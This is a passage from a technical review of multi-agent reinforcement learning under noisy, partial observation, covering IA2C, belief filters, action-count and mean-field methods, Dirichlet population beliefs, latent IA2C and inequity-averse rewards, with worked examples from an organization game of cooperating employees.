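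Their algorithm reaches such an equilibrium without the learners exchanging information. Each agent keeps its policy if it is satisfied with it and may change it otherwise. The main guarantee covers agents that see either the full state, or their own state and the distribution of the other agents across states. With coarser information, the guarantee needs a further assumption about subjective equilibria.

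A subjective equilibrium can be good or bad for the group. An employee who sees only meager orders and mistakenly estimates that self is worth 2 more than group will keep choosing self, and nothing in the employee's table will correct the estimate. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest a similar explanation for their sellers, whose beliefs were right about the prices they charged but untested about all others. The sellers' mistake kept prices high, which benefited them both.

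### When learning alone is enough

The successful pricing programs faced an easier problem than the employees do. With only two sellers, any change in one seller's output moved the price. The price reflected the latest outputs and a fresh demand shock, so no hidden condition built up over time. The programs also played long enough for their partners to stop changing. In a company of four, one employee's choice often has no effect on the outcome, some improvements in health don't show in the orders, and the effects of past choices accumulate in a state that nobody sees.

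Independent learners are most likely to fail when their own observations don't show what their cooperation achieved, or when the effect is too small or too slow to notice before the others change. Memory can solve part of the problem, since an agent that remembers its last action can alternate between two positions it can't tell apart, or learn that dropping a key paid off later. But memory doesn't increase the effect of one employee's choice. In a company of a hundred, Ana would need to try each action about 290 times to notice her effect on the company's health, and her 99 colleagues would be changing their own policies in the meantime.

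## Learning with a model of the other agents

An independent learner attributes everything that follows to its own action. Suppose Ana chooses *group* when the company's health is low, while Ben and Chloe choose *self* and Dev chooses *balance*. The company declines, and Ana lowers her estimate of *group*, although her choice did not cause the decline. In interactive advantage actor-critic (IA2C), each agent predicts what the others do and evaluates its own action in combination with the predicted ones. The agents do not share their actions or policies, and no central program trains them.

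### The algorithm

Each agent has three components:

- The *actor* takes in the order count and the agent's own last reward, and gives a probability for each action.
- The *critic* takes in the same observations, the agent's own action and a predicted action for each other agent. It estimates the agent's own discounted reward from there on.
- The *belief filter* turns private reports into the predicted actions. It keeps a probability for each of several candidate models of a colleague and updates these by Bayes' rule.

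The candidates are the five simple rules that He and colleagues wrote by hand. "Always self", "always balance" and "always group" don't depend on the orders. "Group when meager" switches from group to balance to self as orders rise, and "self when meager" does the reverse.

Suppose Ana works only with Ben and gives each candidate a probability of 0.2. Orders have been meager for two steps, and Ana receives a report that Ben chose group. The filter multiplies the probabilities of the two candidates that predicted group by 0.8 and those of the other three by 0.1. After rescaling, "always group" and "group when meager" have a probability of 0.42 each, and the others 0.05 each.

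Orders then rise to "several", and the two leading candidates predict different actions. Combining the candidates' predictions gives a probability of 0.53 that Ben will choose balance next, 0.42 for group and 0.05 for self. The filter draws one action at random with these probabilities and passes it to the critic.

The prediction affects learning through the advantage estimate. Let o be the public observation, a Ana's action and â the action predicted for Ben, with primes marking the next step:

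A(o, a, â) = average of [ r + γ · Q(o′, a′, â′) − Q(o, a, â) ]

The average runs over sampled steps. The actor then changes its weights θ in the direction

average of [ ∇θ log π(a | o) · A(o, a, â) ]

where π(a | o) is the actor's probability of choosing a, so a positive advantage makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

For example, Ana and Ben both choose group and she earns 1. Her critic valued the current step at 14. If the filter predicts that Ben will choose balance next, and the critic values the next step at 16, the advantage is 1 + 0.9 × 16 − 14 = 1.4. If it predicts self, and the critic values the next step at 12, the advantage is 1 + 0.9 × 12 − 14 = −2.2. A wrong prediction can therefore change the sign of the advantage, so that Ana learns to choose group less often instead of more often, or the reverse.

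Taken literally, the published formula means the actor learns only while the critic is still wrong. The formula compares the critic's estimate for an action with a later estimate for the same action, whereas the usual advantage, Q − V, compares the action with the agent's average prospects. Once the critic is accurate, its two estimates agree on average, so the published advantage averages zero for every action. If group is worth 14 and self 12, the usual advantage favours group, but the published one favours neither. The derivation He and colleagues start from uses V and doesn't have this problem.

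### What remains after training

Only the critic uses the filter, and the critic is used only to train the actor, so an agent needs neither after training. In a later paper on a version that replaces the filter with a learned network, He and colleagues give two reasons why the actor does not receive the network's output. The network needs the agent's latest action as an input, so its output would come too late to help choose that action. They also cite a warning that a policy with access to such inferred information can become overoptimistic.

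Under this design, a trained employee acts on orders and pay and ignores private reports. If Ana starts choosing self, Ben may receive a correct report of it at every step, but he can respond only if orders or his own pay change. IA2C agents therefore can't learn the schemes that sustain cooperation by responding to private reports. Their policies are closer to the public strategies of repeated games, although they also depend on pay, which depends partly on the agent's own action.

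### The 2021 experiments

He and colleagues compared IA2C with four alternatives in the Organization game, at a discount factor of 0.9 and, except where they varied it, a noise level of 0.2:

- A version of IA2C that does not see its last reward but has *recurrent networks*, which carry a memory from step to step.
- Independent actor-critic, which has no belief filter.
- MADDPG, in which each agent's critic normally has access to the other agents' policies during training.
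- COMA, in which a central critic compares an agent's action with the alternatives it could have taken while the others' actions stay fixed.

MADDPG and COMA normally use exact information about the other agents. To imitate private reports, He and colleagues switched off the exchange of policies in MADDPG and gave each agent a noisy version of the others' actions. In COMA, they added noise to the actions given to the central critic.

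| Method | Episodes to converge, two employees | Episodes to converge, four employees | Noise in private reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| IA2C | About 20,000 | About 20,000 | Reliable up to 0.3 |
| Recurrent version without the reward | About 30,000 | About 30,000 | Not reported |
| MADDPG | Almost twice as many | Not run | Failures from about 0.1, no successes beyond 0.4 |
| COMA | Almost twice as many | Not run | Failures from about 0.1, no successes beyond 0.35 |
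| Independent actor-critic | Converged to a worse policy | Converged to a worse policy | Not reported |

The four-employee results come from five runs of each method. IA2C took about 3 hours on an ordinary quad-core processor, and the recurrent version took about 10. With eight employees, IA2C still reached the optimum, but it took 61,000 episodes and 69 hours, about seven and a half times as long per episode as with four employees. There are 78,125 combinations of candidates with seven colleagues, compared with 125 with three, so larger groups need a different representation.

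He and colleagues trained each method ten times at each noise level and counted the runs that found the optimal joint policy. IA2C began to fail at noise levels above 0.3. They write that it failed completely beyond 0.5, although they tested no level higher than 0.5. A variant of IA2C with both the reward and recurrent networks did slightly better, but needed almost twice as many episodes.

Private reports still carry information at a noise level of 0.5, but an agent needs more of them to reach the same certainty. The colleague's policy can change while the agent collects them.

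### How much the belief filter explains

The noise test is the best evidence that the filter helps. When reports are accurate, MADDPG and COMA also find the optimum. IA2C outperforms them as the noise grows, as one would expect if its advantage came from filtering out errors.

IA2C also had information that the other methods lacked, because its filter uses the exact probability of each kind of error. MADDPG and COMA received noisy actions with no correction for the noise. IA2C could perform worse if it had the wrong noise level, which He and colleagues did not test. Suppose the true level is 0.4 but the filter assumes 0.2, and the two candidates are "always self" and "always group". Two reports of group would raise the probability of "always group" from 0.5 to 0.985, when the correct figure is 0.9.

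The candidate list gives IA2C a second advantage. None of the five candidates is exactly right, but "group when meager" matches the optimal joint policy when orders are meager and when there are many, so it can differ from it only when there are several. Five rules chosen at random from the 2,187 possible ones would be unlikely to include one so close. An agent facing an unfamiliar game would not have such a list.

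He and colleagues attribute the faster learning to the filter's predictions, which were right in about 88.6 percent of episodes. But faster learning could also have made the predictions more accurate, since a colleague who has settled into a routine is easier to predict. To separate the two effects, one could train the same actor and critic with raw reports instead of the filter's predictions, and again with the colleague's true actions. The comparison with independent actor-critic doesn't separate them, because that method lacks the filter and also has a critic that ignores colleagues' actions.

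The number of runs is also small. Ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74 percent, so "reliable up to 0.3" is a rough boundary.

The game's small size also makes it easier. If the follow-up paper describes the optimum correctly, a central program could have searched for it by trying each of the 729 pairs of policies based on the current order count 27 times in the 20,000 episodes that IA2C needed. The employees must learn separately, but the result provides little evidence about games with more states and longer plans.

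The experiments test whether the employees reach the best total, but not whether any of them could earn more by deviating. In the four-employee result, the two who choose "group" would earn more in the current step by switching to "self". One could test whether the arrangement is an equilibrium by holding the policies of three trained employees fixed and computing the fourth's best reply, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did with pricing programs.

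### What newer methods assume

IA2C needs a list of candidate models and the noise level. Shukla, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Social Learning*, propose a method that learns its candidate models during play. Belief-I2Q, which Pritz and Leung (2025) propose in *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, instead trains a model of the hidden state in advance.

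| | IA2C | Epistemic Social Learning | Belief-I2Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of other agents | Five hand-written rules | Action probabilities learned during play | None; assumes teammates do their part |
| Hidden state | Recent order counts stand in for it | None in the test games | Learned from examples labelled with the true state |
| Errors in signals about actions | Knows how often they occur | Treats signals as correct in the noise tests | Uses no separate reports of actions |
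| Rewards | Each agent's own, learned by experience | The learner's own, from known payoffs | One reward shared by all |
| Other agents in the tests | All learn at the same time | Change on a schedule unaffected by the learner | All learn at the same time |

### Learning the candidates during play

In Epistemic Social Learning, the candidates are *prototypes*, each of which is a set of probabilities over actions. The learner keeps a separate belief about each opponent but shares the prototypes across all of them. It works as follows:

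1. The learner averages the prototypes, weighted by its belief about the opponent, to predict the opponent's next action.
2. It chooses an action at random, favouring those with a higher expected payoff against that prediction.
3. It receives a signal about what the opponent did and updates its belief by Bayes' rule.
4. After every two signals, it adjusts the prototypes to fit the observed actions better. A prototype that had a probability of 0.9 gets nine times the weight of one that had 0.1.

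The method also keeps every prototype's probability above a small floor, which helps when an opponent changes. Suppose the prototypes are "always self" and "always group", and reports have a noise level of 0.2. After ten more reports of group than of self, an ordinary Bayesian learner needs ten reports of self to return to even odds. With a floor of 0.01, three reports of self raise the probability of "always self" to 0.84.

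Shukla and colleagues tested this on twelve two-player games with three actions each: four cooperative, four about coordination and four adversarial. One learner faced three opponents over 1,000 rounds. The opponents changed their behaviour every 200 rounds and also at random, with probability 0.01 per round. Shukla and colleagues measured *post-switch regret*, the total payoff the learner lost in the 100 rounds after each change, compared with the best response to the opponent's true behaviour.

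The experiments compared the method with three others. The first, online EM (expectation-maximisation), is a standard way to learn prototypes from a stream of data. The second keeps the random prototypes it started with. The third also keeps its prototypes fixed but allows for the possibility that an opponent has just changed. Some tests introduced errors into the signals, split evenly between the two other actions as in the Organization game, and others removed signals altogether.

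| Signals about the opponents' actions | Epistemic Social Learning | Online EM | Fixed prototypes | Fixed prototypes, allowing for changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 163.0 | 187.1 | 203.6 | 207.8 |
| 10% wrong | 171.0 | 188.7 | 199.6 | 211.3 |
| 20% wrong | 177.0 | 190.7 | 195.3 | 218.4 |
| 40% missing | 173.1 | 192.2 | 203.2 | 221.9 |
| 60% missing | 182.4 | 196.2 | 205.3 | 236.1 |

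Epistemic Social Learning had the lowest average regret in every condition, though not in every type of game. At the Organization game's noise level of 0.2, its regret was about 9 percent higher than with correct signals, even though it treated every signal as true. One likely reason is that the errors become part of the learned prototypes. An opponent who always chooses one action appears to choose it 80 percent of the time, but the best response often stays the same. The noise also cut its lead over fixed prototypes from about 41 to 18, and the confidence interval for the smaller gap includes zero.

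Two of the results are relevant to IA2C. Replacing the learned prototypes with fixed ones raised regret by 40.7, while choosing actions without beliefs raised it by 16.8. A fixed list of candidates can therefore increase regret when opponents change, although IA2C's hand-written list is probably better than the random prototypes in this test.

Better predictions also did not always lead to better decisions. The method that allowed for changes predicted opponents' actions best after a change, yet it had the highest regret of the four. A prediction error increases regret only if it changes the agent's best response, and then even a small error can increase it a lot. An accuracy of 88.6 percent is therefore weak evidence that the belief filter makes IA2C learn better policies.

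The tests leave out much of the employees' problem. The games have no hidden state, the learner knows the payoffs, and its actions don't affect when its opponents change. Prototypes also don't depend on public signals. If Ben chooses group when orders are meager and balance when there are several, the method has to treat each change in orders as a change in Ben, whereas IA2C's "group when meager" candidate predicts his switch. Shukla and colleagues mention state-dependent prototypes as an untested extension.

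### Learning a belief about the state in advance

Pritz and Leung's method has two stages. In the first, agents act at random while a simulator records the true state. Each agent trains a network to estimate the state from its own history of observations and actions, and to represent the estimate's uncertainty. In the second, the agents no longer see the true state. They learn to act from their current observation and the network's estimate, without exchanging information.

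The second stage extends I2Q, a 2022 method by Jiang and Lu for teams. An I2Q agent learns the value of moving from one situation to another, and values its own action by the best situation that could follow. It assumes that its teammates will act to bring that situation about. In the earlier example of two colleagues choosing between an old and a new procedure, an I2Q agent values switching at 10 and staying at 0, so both switch, whereas independent learners can give up on the new procedure.

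That optimism depends on shared rewards. An employee in the Organization game who expected colleagues to do whatever was best for her would choose self and leave the group choices to them. If every employee reasoned this way, the company would decline. I2Q's guarantees also assume that the same joint action in the same state always has the same result, which is true of the company's health.

Pritz and Leung compared Belief-I2Q with I2Q and *hysteretic Q-learning*, both of which used recurrent networks instead of a separate model of the state. Hysteretic Q-learning learns more from results that are better than expected than from those that are worse, because a teammate may have caused a bad result. Over three runs per task, Belief-I2Q finished ahead of both methods in three grid tasks. In the oracle task, agents had to visit an oracle that briefly revealed which of three treasures was real.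 In the gathering task, they gathered treasures, and in the escape task, they collected keys to escape from a room they could see only in part. Belief-I2Q learned faster than the other methods in the oracle and escape tasks but more slowly in the gathering task.

All three methods did poorly in HoneyComb, where ten agents start in the middle of a field with rewards at its six corners. Only two agents know which corners have larger rewards, and the others would have to infer this from how those two move. The network had learned from random movement, which carries no information about what the informed agents know.

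The same problem would affect the employees. Suppose Ana and Ben are the only employees, and Ana thinks medium and high health are equally likely. She chooses group, and orders stay at "several". If Ben chooses each action a third of the time, the probability that health is now high is 0.67, and a network trained on random play would learn this figure. If Ben has since learned to choose balance in this situation, the correct probability is 1, because health must have risen from medium to high. The network would need retraining as the employees' policies changed to keep its estimates accurate, and someone would have to reveal the company's true health again each time.

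## Learning among a hundred agents

The original IA2C needed 69 hours of training to reach the optimum with eight employees. In a company of a hundred, Ana's 99 colleagues have 3⁹⁹, or about 1.7 × 10⁴⁷, possible combinations of actions. Most of these combinations differ only in who does what, and the company's health depends only on how many employees choose each action.

A game has *action anonymity* if it matters how many agents choose each action but not which agents do. An *action configuration* lists these counts. If Ben chooses balance while Chloe and Dev choose group, the configuration of Ana's colleagues is 0 self, 1 balance and 2 group, or (0, 1, 2). It would be the same if Chloe or Dev were the one choosing balance. With N colleagues and three actions, there are (N + 1)(N + 2)/2 configurations.

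| Colleagues | Joint actions | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 10 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 36 |
| 99 | 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ | 5,050 |
| 999 | 4 × 10⁴⁷⁶ | 500,500 |

In *Many Agent Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, each agent's critic takes a configuration as input instead of a list of predicted actions. A neural network could accept a list of 99 actions, but it would have to learn from experience that swapping Ben's and Chloe's actions changes nothing.

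Researchers had already used the idea for planning. *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015) describes a protest whose intensity depends on how many peaceful and disruptive protesters arrive, not on who they are. If there are several types of agent, a planner can count each type separately. In the wildfire example of *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (2019), helicopters and ground crews put out fires at different rates, but the helicopters are interchangeable with one another. A company of 90 employees and 10 managers, each with three actions, would have 4,186 × 66 = 276,276 possible combinations of action counts.

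In the Organization game, counts keep all the information about health and rewards but not all the information in the private reports. The many-agent method assumes that private observations also depend only on the counts, but a report that Ben chose self is about Ben. With only the counts, Ana knows that she received 24 reports of "self" but not which agents they were about, so she can't single out Ben for punishment. This makes little difference to IA2C, because its trained actors don't use private reports.

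### From beliefs about individuals to counts

Ana can't see her colleagues' actions, so she needs a probability for each configuration. She can calculate these from her separate beliefs about each colleague, using a procedure that Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Bhat published in 2011:

1. Start with the count (0, 0, 0), which has probability 1.
2. Take one colleague. For every count so far and every action this colleague might choose, add one to that action and multiply the two probabilities.
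3. If several routes lead to the same count, add their probabilities together.
4. Repeat with the next colleague until everyone is included.

Suppose Ana thinks Ben will choose group with probability 0.9 and self with probability 0.1. She thinks Chloe is equally likely to choose balance or group, and Dev will choose self with probability 0.8 and group with probability 0.2. The table lists counts in the order self, balance, group.

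| Colleagues included | Possible counts and their probabilities |
|---|---|
| Ben | (1, 0, 0): 0.1; (0, 0, 1): 0.9 |
| Ben and Chloe | (1, 1, 0): 0.05; (1, 0, 1): 0.05; (0, 1, 1): 0.45; (0, 0, 2): 0.45 |
| Ben, Chloe and Dev | (2, 1, 0): 0.04; (2, 0, 1): 0.04; (1, 1, 1): 0.37; (1, 0, 2): 0.37; (0, 1, 2): 0.09; (0, 0, 3): 0.09 |

The count (1, 1, 1) arises either if Ben chooses self and Dev chooses group, which has probability 0.01, or if Ben chooses group and Dev chooses self, which has probability 0.36. From the last row, Ana can work out that health will rise with probability 0.92 if she chooses group and 0.18 if she chooses self.

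With 99 colleagues, the procedure takes about 500,000 multiplications. Doubling the number of colleagues multiplies the work by about eight. With a full list of joint actions, each additional colleague would triple the work.

The published formula for updating beliefs with these counts has a flaw similar to the one in the two-step formula in the 2021 paper. Taken literally, it multiplies the probability of every candidate model of Ben by the same number, so Ana's reports would not change her beliefs about him. To learn about Ben, she would need to calculate the distribution of counts separately for each action he might have taken.

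### Averaging over neighbours

*Mean-field* learning, which Yang, Luo and colleagues introduced in 2018, simplifies the problem further. Each agent replaces all the others with one imaginary agent that takes their average action. For the count (1, 1, 2), the average is 25 percent self, 25 percent balance and 50 percent group. If the agent averages over everyone and knows how many there are, it can recover the counts exactly. The agent loses information when it averages only over its *neighbours*, the agents it interacts with directly, and treats its situation as a set of separate pairs.

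Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev sit around a table, and each interacts only with the people on either side. Ana chooses self, Ben balance, and Chloe and Dev group. The company as a whole has a group outcome, but between Ana and Ben alone, self outnumbers group, so this pair appears to earn no group reward. In the four-employee example from *Many Agent Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, adding up the pairs' rewards leads to joint actions worth 12, while this split is worth 13.

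He and colleagues then trained companies of 27 to 100 agents on five networks. In the fully connected network, all agents are neighbours. The tree resembles a hierarchy, the star a firm with subsidiary units, and the lattice a grid. In the circle, each agent has two neighbours. They combined each of counting and mean-field averaging with both IA2C and MADDPG, and the choice between IA2C and MADDPG affected only the training time. The table shows the total value of the policies the agents reached.

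| Method and network | 27 agents | 100 agents | Share of the optimum at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts, any network | 3,180 | 11,910 | 100% |
| Mean field, fully connected | 3,180 | 11,910 | 100% |
| Mean field, circle | 2,700 | 9,960 | 84% |
| Mean field, lattice | 2,820 | 9,450 | 79% |
| Mean field, star | 1,740 | 6,120 | 51% |
| Mean field, tree | 1,620 | 6,000 | 50% |

He and colleagues attribute the poor results on the star and the tree to the many neighbourhoods of only two agents in these structures. On the tree, the total is exactly 60 per agent at every size they tested, so the agents may have settled on the same policy regardless of company size.

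Health and rewards depend on the whole staff in every network, so the network determines only whose actions a mean-field agent averages. The agents that count actions always count everyone. The experiment therefore shows the loss from looking only at one's neighbours, which a mean-field agent avoids if it averages over the whole company. In a company where 60 people choose self and 40 choose group, about 64 percent of agents on a circle would see no majority for self among their two neighbours.

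Mean-field learning needed about 43 percent fewer episodes on average across all networks and sizes. On four of the five networks, however, it learned faster but reached a worse policy. The reduction is a clear gain only on the fully connected network, where both methods reached the optimum.

### A belief about the whole staff

The counting method still requires a list of candidate models for each colleague. *Reinforcement learning in many-agent settings under partial observability* (He, Doshi and Banerjee, 2022) replaces the list with a single belief, held by each agent, about the staff as a whole. The agent assumes that every colleague chooses self, balance or group with the same unknown probabilities θ, and learns θ from the counts.

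Its belief about θ is a *Dirichlet distribution*, which assigns probabilities to sets of proportions. The distribution has one parameter α for each action, and the probability density of θ is proportional to

θ_self^(α_self − 1) · θ_balance^(α_balance − 1) · θ_group^(α_group − 1)

The parameters work like a tally of past choices. The expected share of each action is its α divided by the sum of all three. If Ana could see her colleagues' actions, she would add the new counts to the tally. For example, if she starts with (1, 1, 1), she expects each action a third of the time. If she then saw 20 of her 100 colleagues choose self, 10 balance and 70 group, her tally would become (21, 11, 71), and she would expect about 20 percent self, 11 percent balance and 69 percent group.

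Because reports can be wrong, she doesn't know which counts to add to her tally. There are 5,151 possible true configurations of 100 colleagues, and each would lead to a different tally. Her exact belief is a weighted mixture of the resulting Dirichlet distributions, which becomes more complicated at every step. He et al. replace the mixture with a single Dirichlet distribution by adding one estimated count C′ to the tally. In the abstract of a 2023 talk at the University of Edinburgh, Doshi described this as a quadratic-time approach.

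### Correcting the counts for noise

He and colleagues considered several ways to choose C′ and used a *rectified* count in their later work. It works backwards from the known error rates. At a noise level of ε = 0.2, a colleague who chose self produces a report of self with probability 0.8, and any other colleague does so with probability 0.1. If 20 of the 100 colleagues chose self, Ana should expect 0.8 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 24 reports of self. In general, with N colleagues and three actions,

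corrected count = (observed count − N · ε/2) / (1 − 3ε/2)

With these numbers, Ana subtracts 10 from each count and divides by 0.7.

| Action | Reports received | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|
| Self | 24 | (24 − 10) / 0.7 = 20 |
| Balance | 17 | (17 − 10) / 0.7 = 10 |
| Group | 59 | (59 − 10) / 0.7 = 70 |

The correction is exact in this example because the reports match their expected numbers. If Ana instead receives 27 reports of self and 56 of group, the corrected counts are about 24, 10 and 66. Dividing by 0.7 turns an error of 3 into one of 4.3. The correction can enlarge errors in the counts by at most a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The factor is 4 at ε = 0.5 and grows without limit as ε approaches 2/3, where the reports carry no information.

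Ana must also know the true noise level. If it is 0.4 and she assumes 0.2, the same staff produces on average 28 reports of self, 24 of balance and 48 of group, which she corrects to about 26, 20 and 54. This is better than using the raw reports, but she still underestimates the number of group choices by about 16.

The formula can give a negative count. If all 100 colleagues choose group, Ana should expect 10 false reports of self, and the count is negative if she receives fewer, which happens about 45 percent of the time. She must then replace it with zero or something similar, because the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution must be positive.

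### Whether larger groups are easier to read

He and colleagues report that the method's predictions become more accurate as the number of agents, N, grows. They support this with a proposition that the observed configuration becomes less likely to differ from the true one as N grows, once N exceeds |A| / log(1/(1 − ε)), where |A| is the number of actions. With three actions and ε = 0.2, this threshold is about 13.

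As worded, the proposition is false. If all N colleagues choose group, the observed configuration is right only if every report is right, because any error adds a report of self or balance. The chance of a wrong configuration is therefore 1 − 0.8ᴺ, which is 49 percent with three colleagues, 96 percent with 14 and almost 100 percent with a hundred. The proof seems to fail because it bounds the probability of one particular wrong configuration, while the number of wrong configurations also grows with N.

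Larger groups give a more accurate estimate of the *share* of each action, because independent errors partly cancel. The table assumes that 20 percent of colleagues choose self, 10 percent balance and 70 percent group. The typical error is one standard deviation of the corrected count.

| Colleagues | Chance that every report is right | Typical error in the number choosing self | The same error as a share of colleagues |
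|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 1.5 | 15 percentage points |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion | 4.6 | 4.6 percentage points |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 15 | 1.5 percentage points |

Accurate shares are enough in a game where the result changes smoothly with them, but in the Organization game a lead of one vote can decide the result. When orders are "several", the optimum described in the follow-up paper requires a hundred employees to split into 50 group choices, 49 self choices and one balance choice. If Ana chooses balance and her colleagues all choose as they should, her reports will show more group than self only about 51 percent of the time, more self than group 43 percent of the time, and a tie otherwise.

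Rectifying the counts doesn't help here because it subtracts the same number from each count and divides the results by a common factor, so the action with the highest count stays the same.

The shared probabilities θ also can't represent employees with fixed roles. If 50 colleagues always choose group and 49 always choose self, the result is the same every time. An agent that knows only the proportions would predict a different number of group choices each time, typically five more or fewer than 50, and would often predict the wrong majority. Separate beliefs about each colleague could capture the roles.

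Yet He and colleagues report that agents with this method learn optimal behaviour in large populations. The wrong predictions matter less because they affect only the critic, while the training rewards depend on what the staff actually did. Once the employees have settled into the right split, each of the 50 who choose group is also decisive, because if any one of them switches to self, self leads by 50 to 49 and health falls. The dilution that hinders independent learners therefore disappears at the optimum, although it makes the optimum harder to reach.

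### Learning the update with a network

In a 2023 preprint, He and colleagues reported that learning with the Dirichlet belief varied a lot between runs, and gave two reasons. The predictions swing widely at first, when the tally is small, and the model can't predict with certainty that everyone will choose the same action. Suppose Ana starts with a tally of (1, 1, 1) and sees all 100 colleagues choose group ten times in a row, without errors. Her tally is then (1, 1, 1001), but she still gives only an 83 percent chance that all of them will choose group next time. The optimum requires everyone to choose group when orders are meager.

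The new method, *latent IA2C*, replaces the belief filter with a pair of neural networks. At each step, the *encoder* takes in the order count, the private reports, the agent's own action and its last estimate of the colleagues' action probabilities. It compresses these into a short list of numbers, 32 in the later version of the paper. The *decoder* uses this list to predict the next order count and update the estimate of the probabilities. The critic also receives the list, in place of a configuration.

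Training the two networks means reducing a total of three quantities:

- the squared error in predicting the next order count;
- a penalty for action probabilities that are unlikely under the Dirichlet belief with the corrected counts;
- the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the decoder's distribution is from the one that the Dirichlet update produces.

The network therefore learns to imitate the Dirichlet update, but it must also represent whatever helps to predict orders, which depend on the hidden state. Unlike the belief networks of Pritz and Leung, it never needs access to the true state.

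In the preprint, companies of 30 and 100 agents reached the optimum in about 2 million steps with latent IA2C and 3.5 million with the Dirichlet belief alone. Latent IA2C also had 32 percent lower variance. Without the KL term, the networks didn't reach the optimum within 5 million steps. LIAM, an earlier method that also uses an encoder and a decoder to model other agents, settled on worse policies, which He and colleagues attribute to the noisy reports.

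A later version of the paper gives different figures, although the 32 percent is unchanged.

| | 2023 preprint | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Latent IA2C, original game | About 2 million steps | About 3 million steps |
| Dirichlet belief, original game | 3.5 million steps | More than 4.5 million steps |
| Dirichlet belief, final policy with 100 agents | Optimal | Significantly worse than latent IA2C |
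| Latent IA2C, open game | 3.5 million steps | About 3.5 million steps |
| Dirichlet belief, open game | 4.5 million steps | 5 million steps |

Latent IA2C learns faster in both versions, but the size of its lead is uncertain, and the versions differ on whether the older method reaches the optimum with a hundred agents. For the hundred-agent comparison, He and colleagues report a p-value of 0.008 from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on five runs, but that test can't give a value below 0.03 with five pairs. The reported value matches the smallest possible two-sided result of the related rank-sum test, so they may have named the wrong test. If so, every run of latent IA2C beat every run of the older method.

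Training on a quad-core computer took about 9 hours with 30 agents and 13 hours with 100. This was roughly an hour longer than with the Dirichlet belief alone, but far less time than the original IA2C needed for eight employees on a different machine.

He et al. attribute Latent IA2C's advantage to the way its network represents the hidden state and the colleagues' actions together. Better predictions about colleagues don't seem to explain it. In the later version, the two methods predicted the next configuration with similar accuracy. Both became more accurate as the number of agents grew, as one would expect if agents estimate shares more accurately in larger groups.

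They also tested the method in a simulated battle between two teams of ten. Each agent sees the area within five cells, and the positions it sees are correct 70 percent of the time. Against opponents that had trained as independent learners, latent IA2C won about 80 percent of battles after 2 million steps, while the other methods were still winning fewer than half. The Dirichlet method needed nearly twice as many steps to do as well.

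### A company that hires and loses staff

When people can join and leave, beliefs about the population are more practical than separate beliefs about each colleague. An agent with separate beliefs must form a new one for every newcomer, with no history to base it on. An agent that knows what proportion of the population behaves in each way can assume that a newcomer will behave like everyone else. That is reasonable for a trained employee but not for one who starts by acting at random.

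In the open Organization game, latent IA2C and the Dirichlet method both learned to hire eight employees, the best number for the manager. Both took longer than in the closed game, according to the preprint, and all methods varied more between runs. LIAM reached 50 to 60 percent of latent IA2C's total reward.

A successful company in this test has only ten people, the original manager and employee plus eight hires. The experiment shows that the method can cope with a changing staff, but it doesn't test a staff of a hundred. A reward that favoured a larger company would test the method on a staff that is both large and changing.

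The open version of the battle game changes the problem less, because no agent leaves permanently. Agents that retreat can reappear on their own side of the field. Latent IA2C needed nearly 4 million steps in this version instead of 2 million, and the Dirichlet method reached similar results.

### Seeing only the agents nearby

In the Organization game, Ana receives a report on every colleague, and some reports are wrong. In many large groups, agents see a few others accurately and the rest not at all. *Partially Observable Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) studies battles between two teams of 25 in which each agent sees only about six to eight of the 50 agents on average.

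Their agents also keep a Dirichlet belief, but about the average action of the whole population. Each agent adds the actions it sees to the tally, then draws several random samples from the belief and averages them to estimate that average. It uses this estimate in Q-learning in place of the true average. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues use samples rather than the expected shares because the randomness encourages exploration and helps agents escape poor policies.

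In a harder setting, an agent sees another at distance d with probability e⁻ᵈ, which is about 37 percent at distance 1 and 5 percent at distance 3. A second version of the method also estimates how far away other agents tend to be, so an agent can adjust how much risk it takes based on how many others it probably does not see.

The new method was compared with independent learners and two mean-field methods that average over the agents they can see. Over 1,000 games in each pairing, it won more than half against every rival in three settings: a battle, a battle with food to collect, and a contest between 20 predators and 40 prey. The differences in reward during training were also significant in the two battle settings, but not between predators and prey. The ordinary mean-field methods sometimes lost to independent learners, which ignore the average, so using a poor estimate of the group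 can give worse results than using no estimate.

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues also prove that the learned values stay within a fixed distance of those in a Nash equilibrium. This guarantee is weak because an agent could satisfy it and still prefer the wrong action. Part of the distance shrinks as agents draw more samples, but the rest is at least twice the largest difference in value between any two of an agent's own actions. The proof also assumes that agents can see the full state, which they can't do in the experiments.

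An agent that sees only its neighbours also has to assume that they are typical. In a battle they may not be, since agents at the front attack while those at the back move forward. Even if they are typical, a few accurate observations can be less informative than many noisy ones. Suppose 20 percent of Ana's 99 colleagues choose self. If she sees seven of them at random without error, her estimate of that share will typically be off by about 15 percentage points. If she gets reports on all 99, each wrong one time in five, it will be off by about 5.

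## Changing rewards, signals and partners

IA2C and its successors give each agent a better picture of the others without changing the game. A designer can instead keep simple independent learners and change their situation. Extra rewards change the agents' goals, while a new signal or a choice of partners only gives them new ways to reach the goals they already have.

### Caring about what others earn

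The economists Fehr and Schmidt proposed in 1999 that many people dislike earning less than others and also, usually less strongly, dislike earning more. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built this *inequity aversion* into learning agents. Each agent i learns from an adjusted reward:

uᵢ = rᵢ − A/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − G/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

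The agent's actual reward is rᵢ, N is the number of agents, and the sums run over the others. A sets how much the agent loses by being behind (envy), and G how much it loses by being ahead (guilt). Players in these games rarely earn their rewards in the same step, so the formula compares running totals in which older rewards fade, with λ between 0 and 1:

eᵢ,ₜ = γλ · eᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + rᵢ,ₜ

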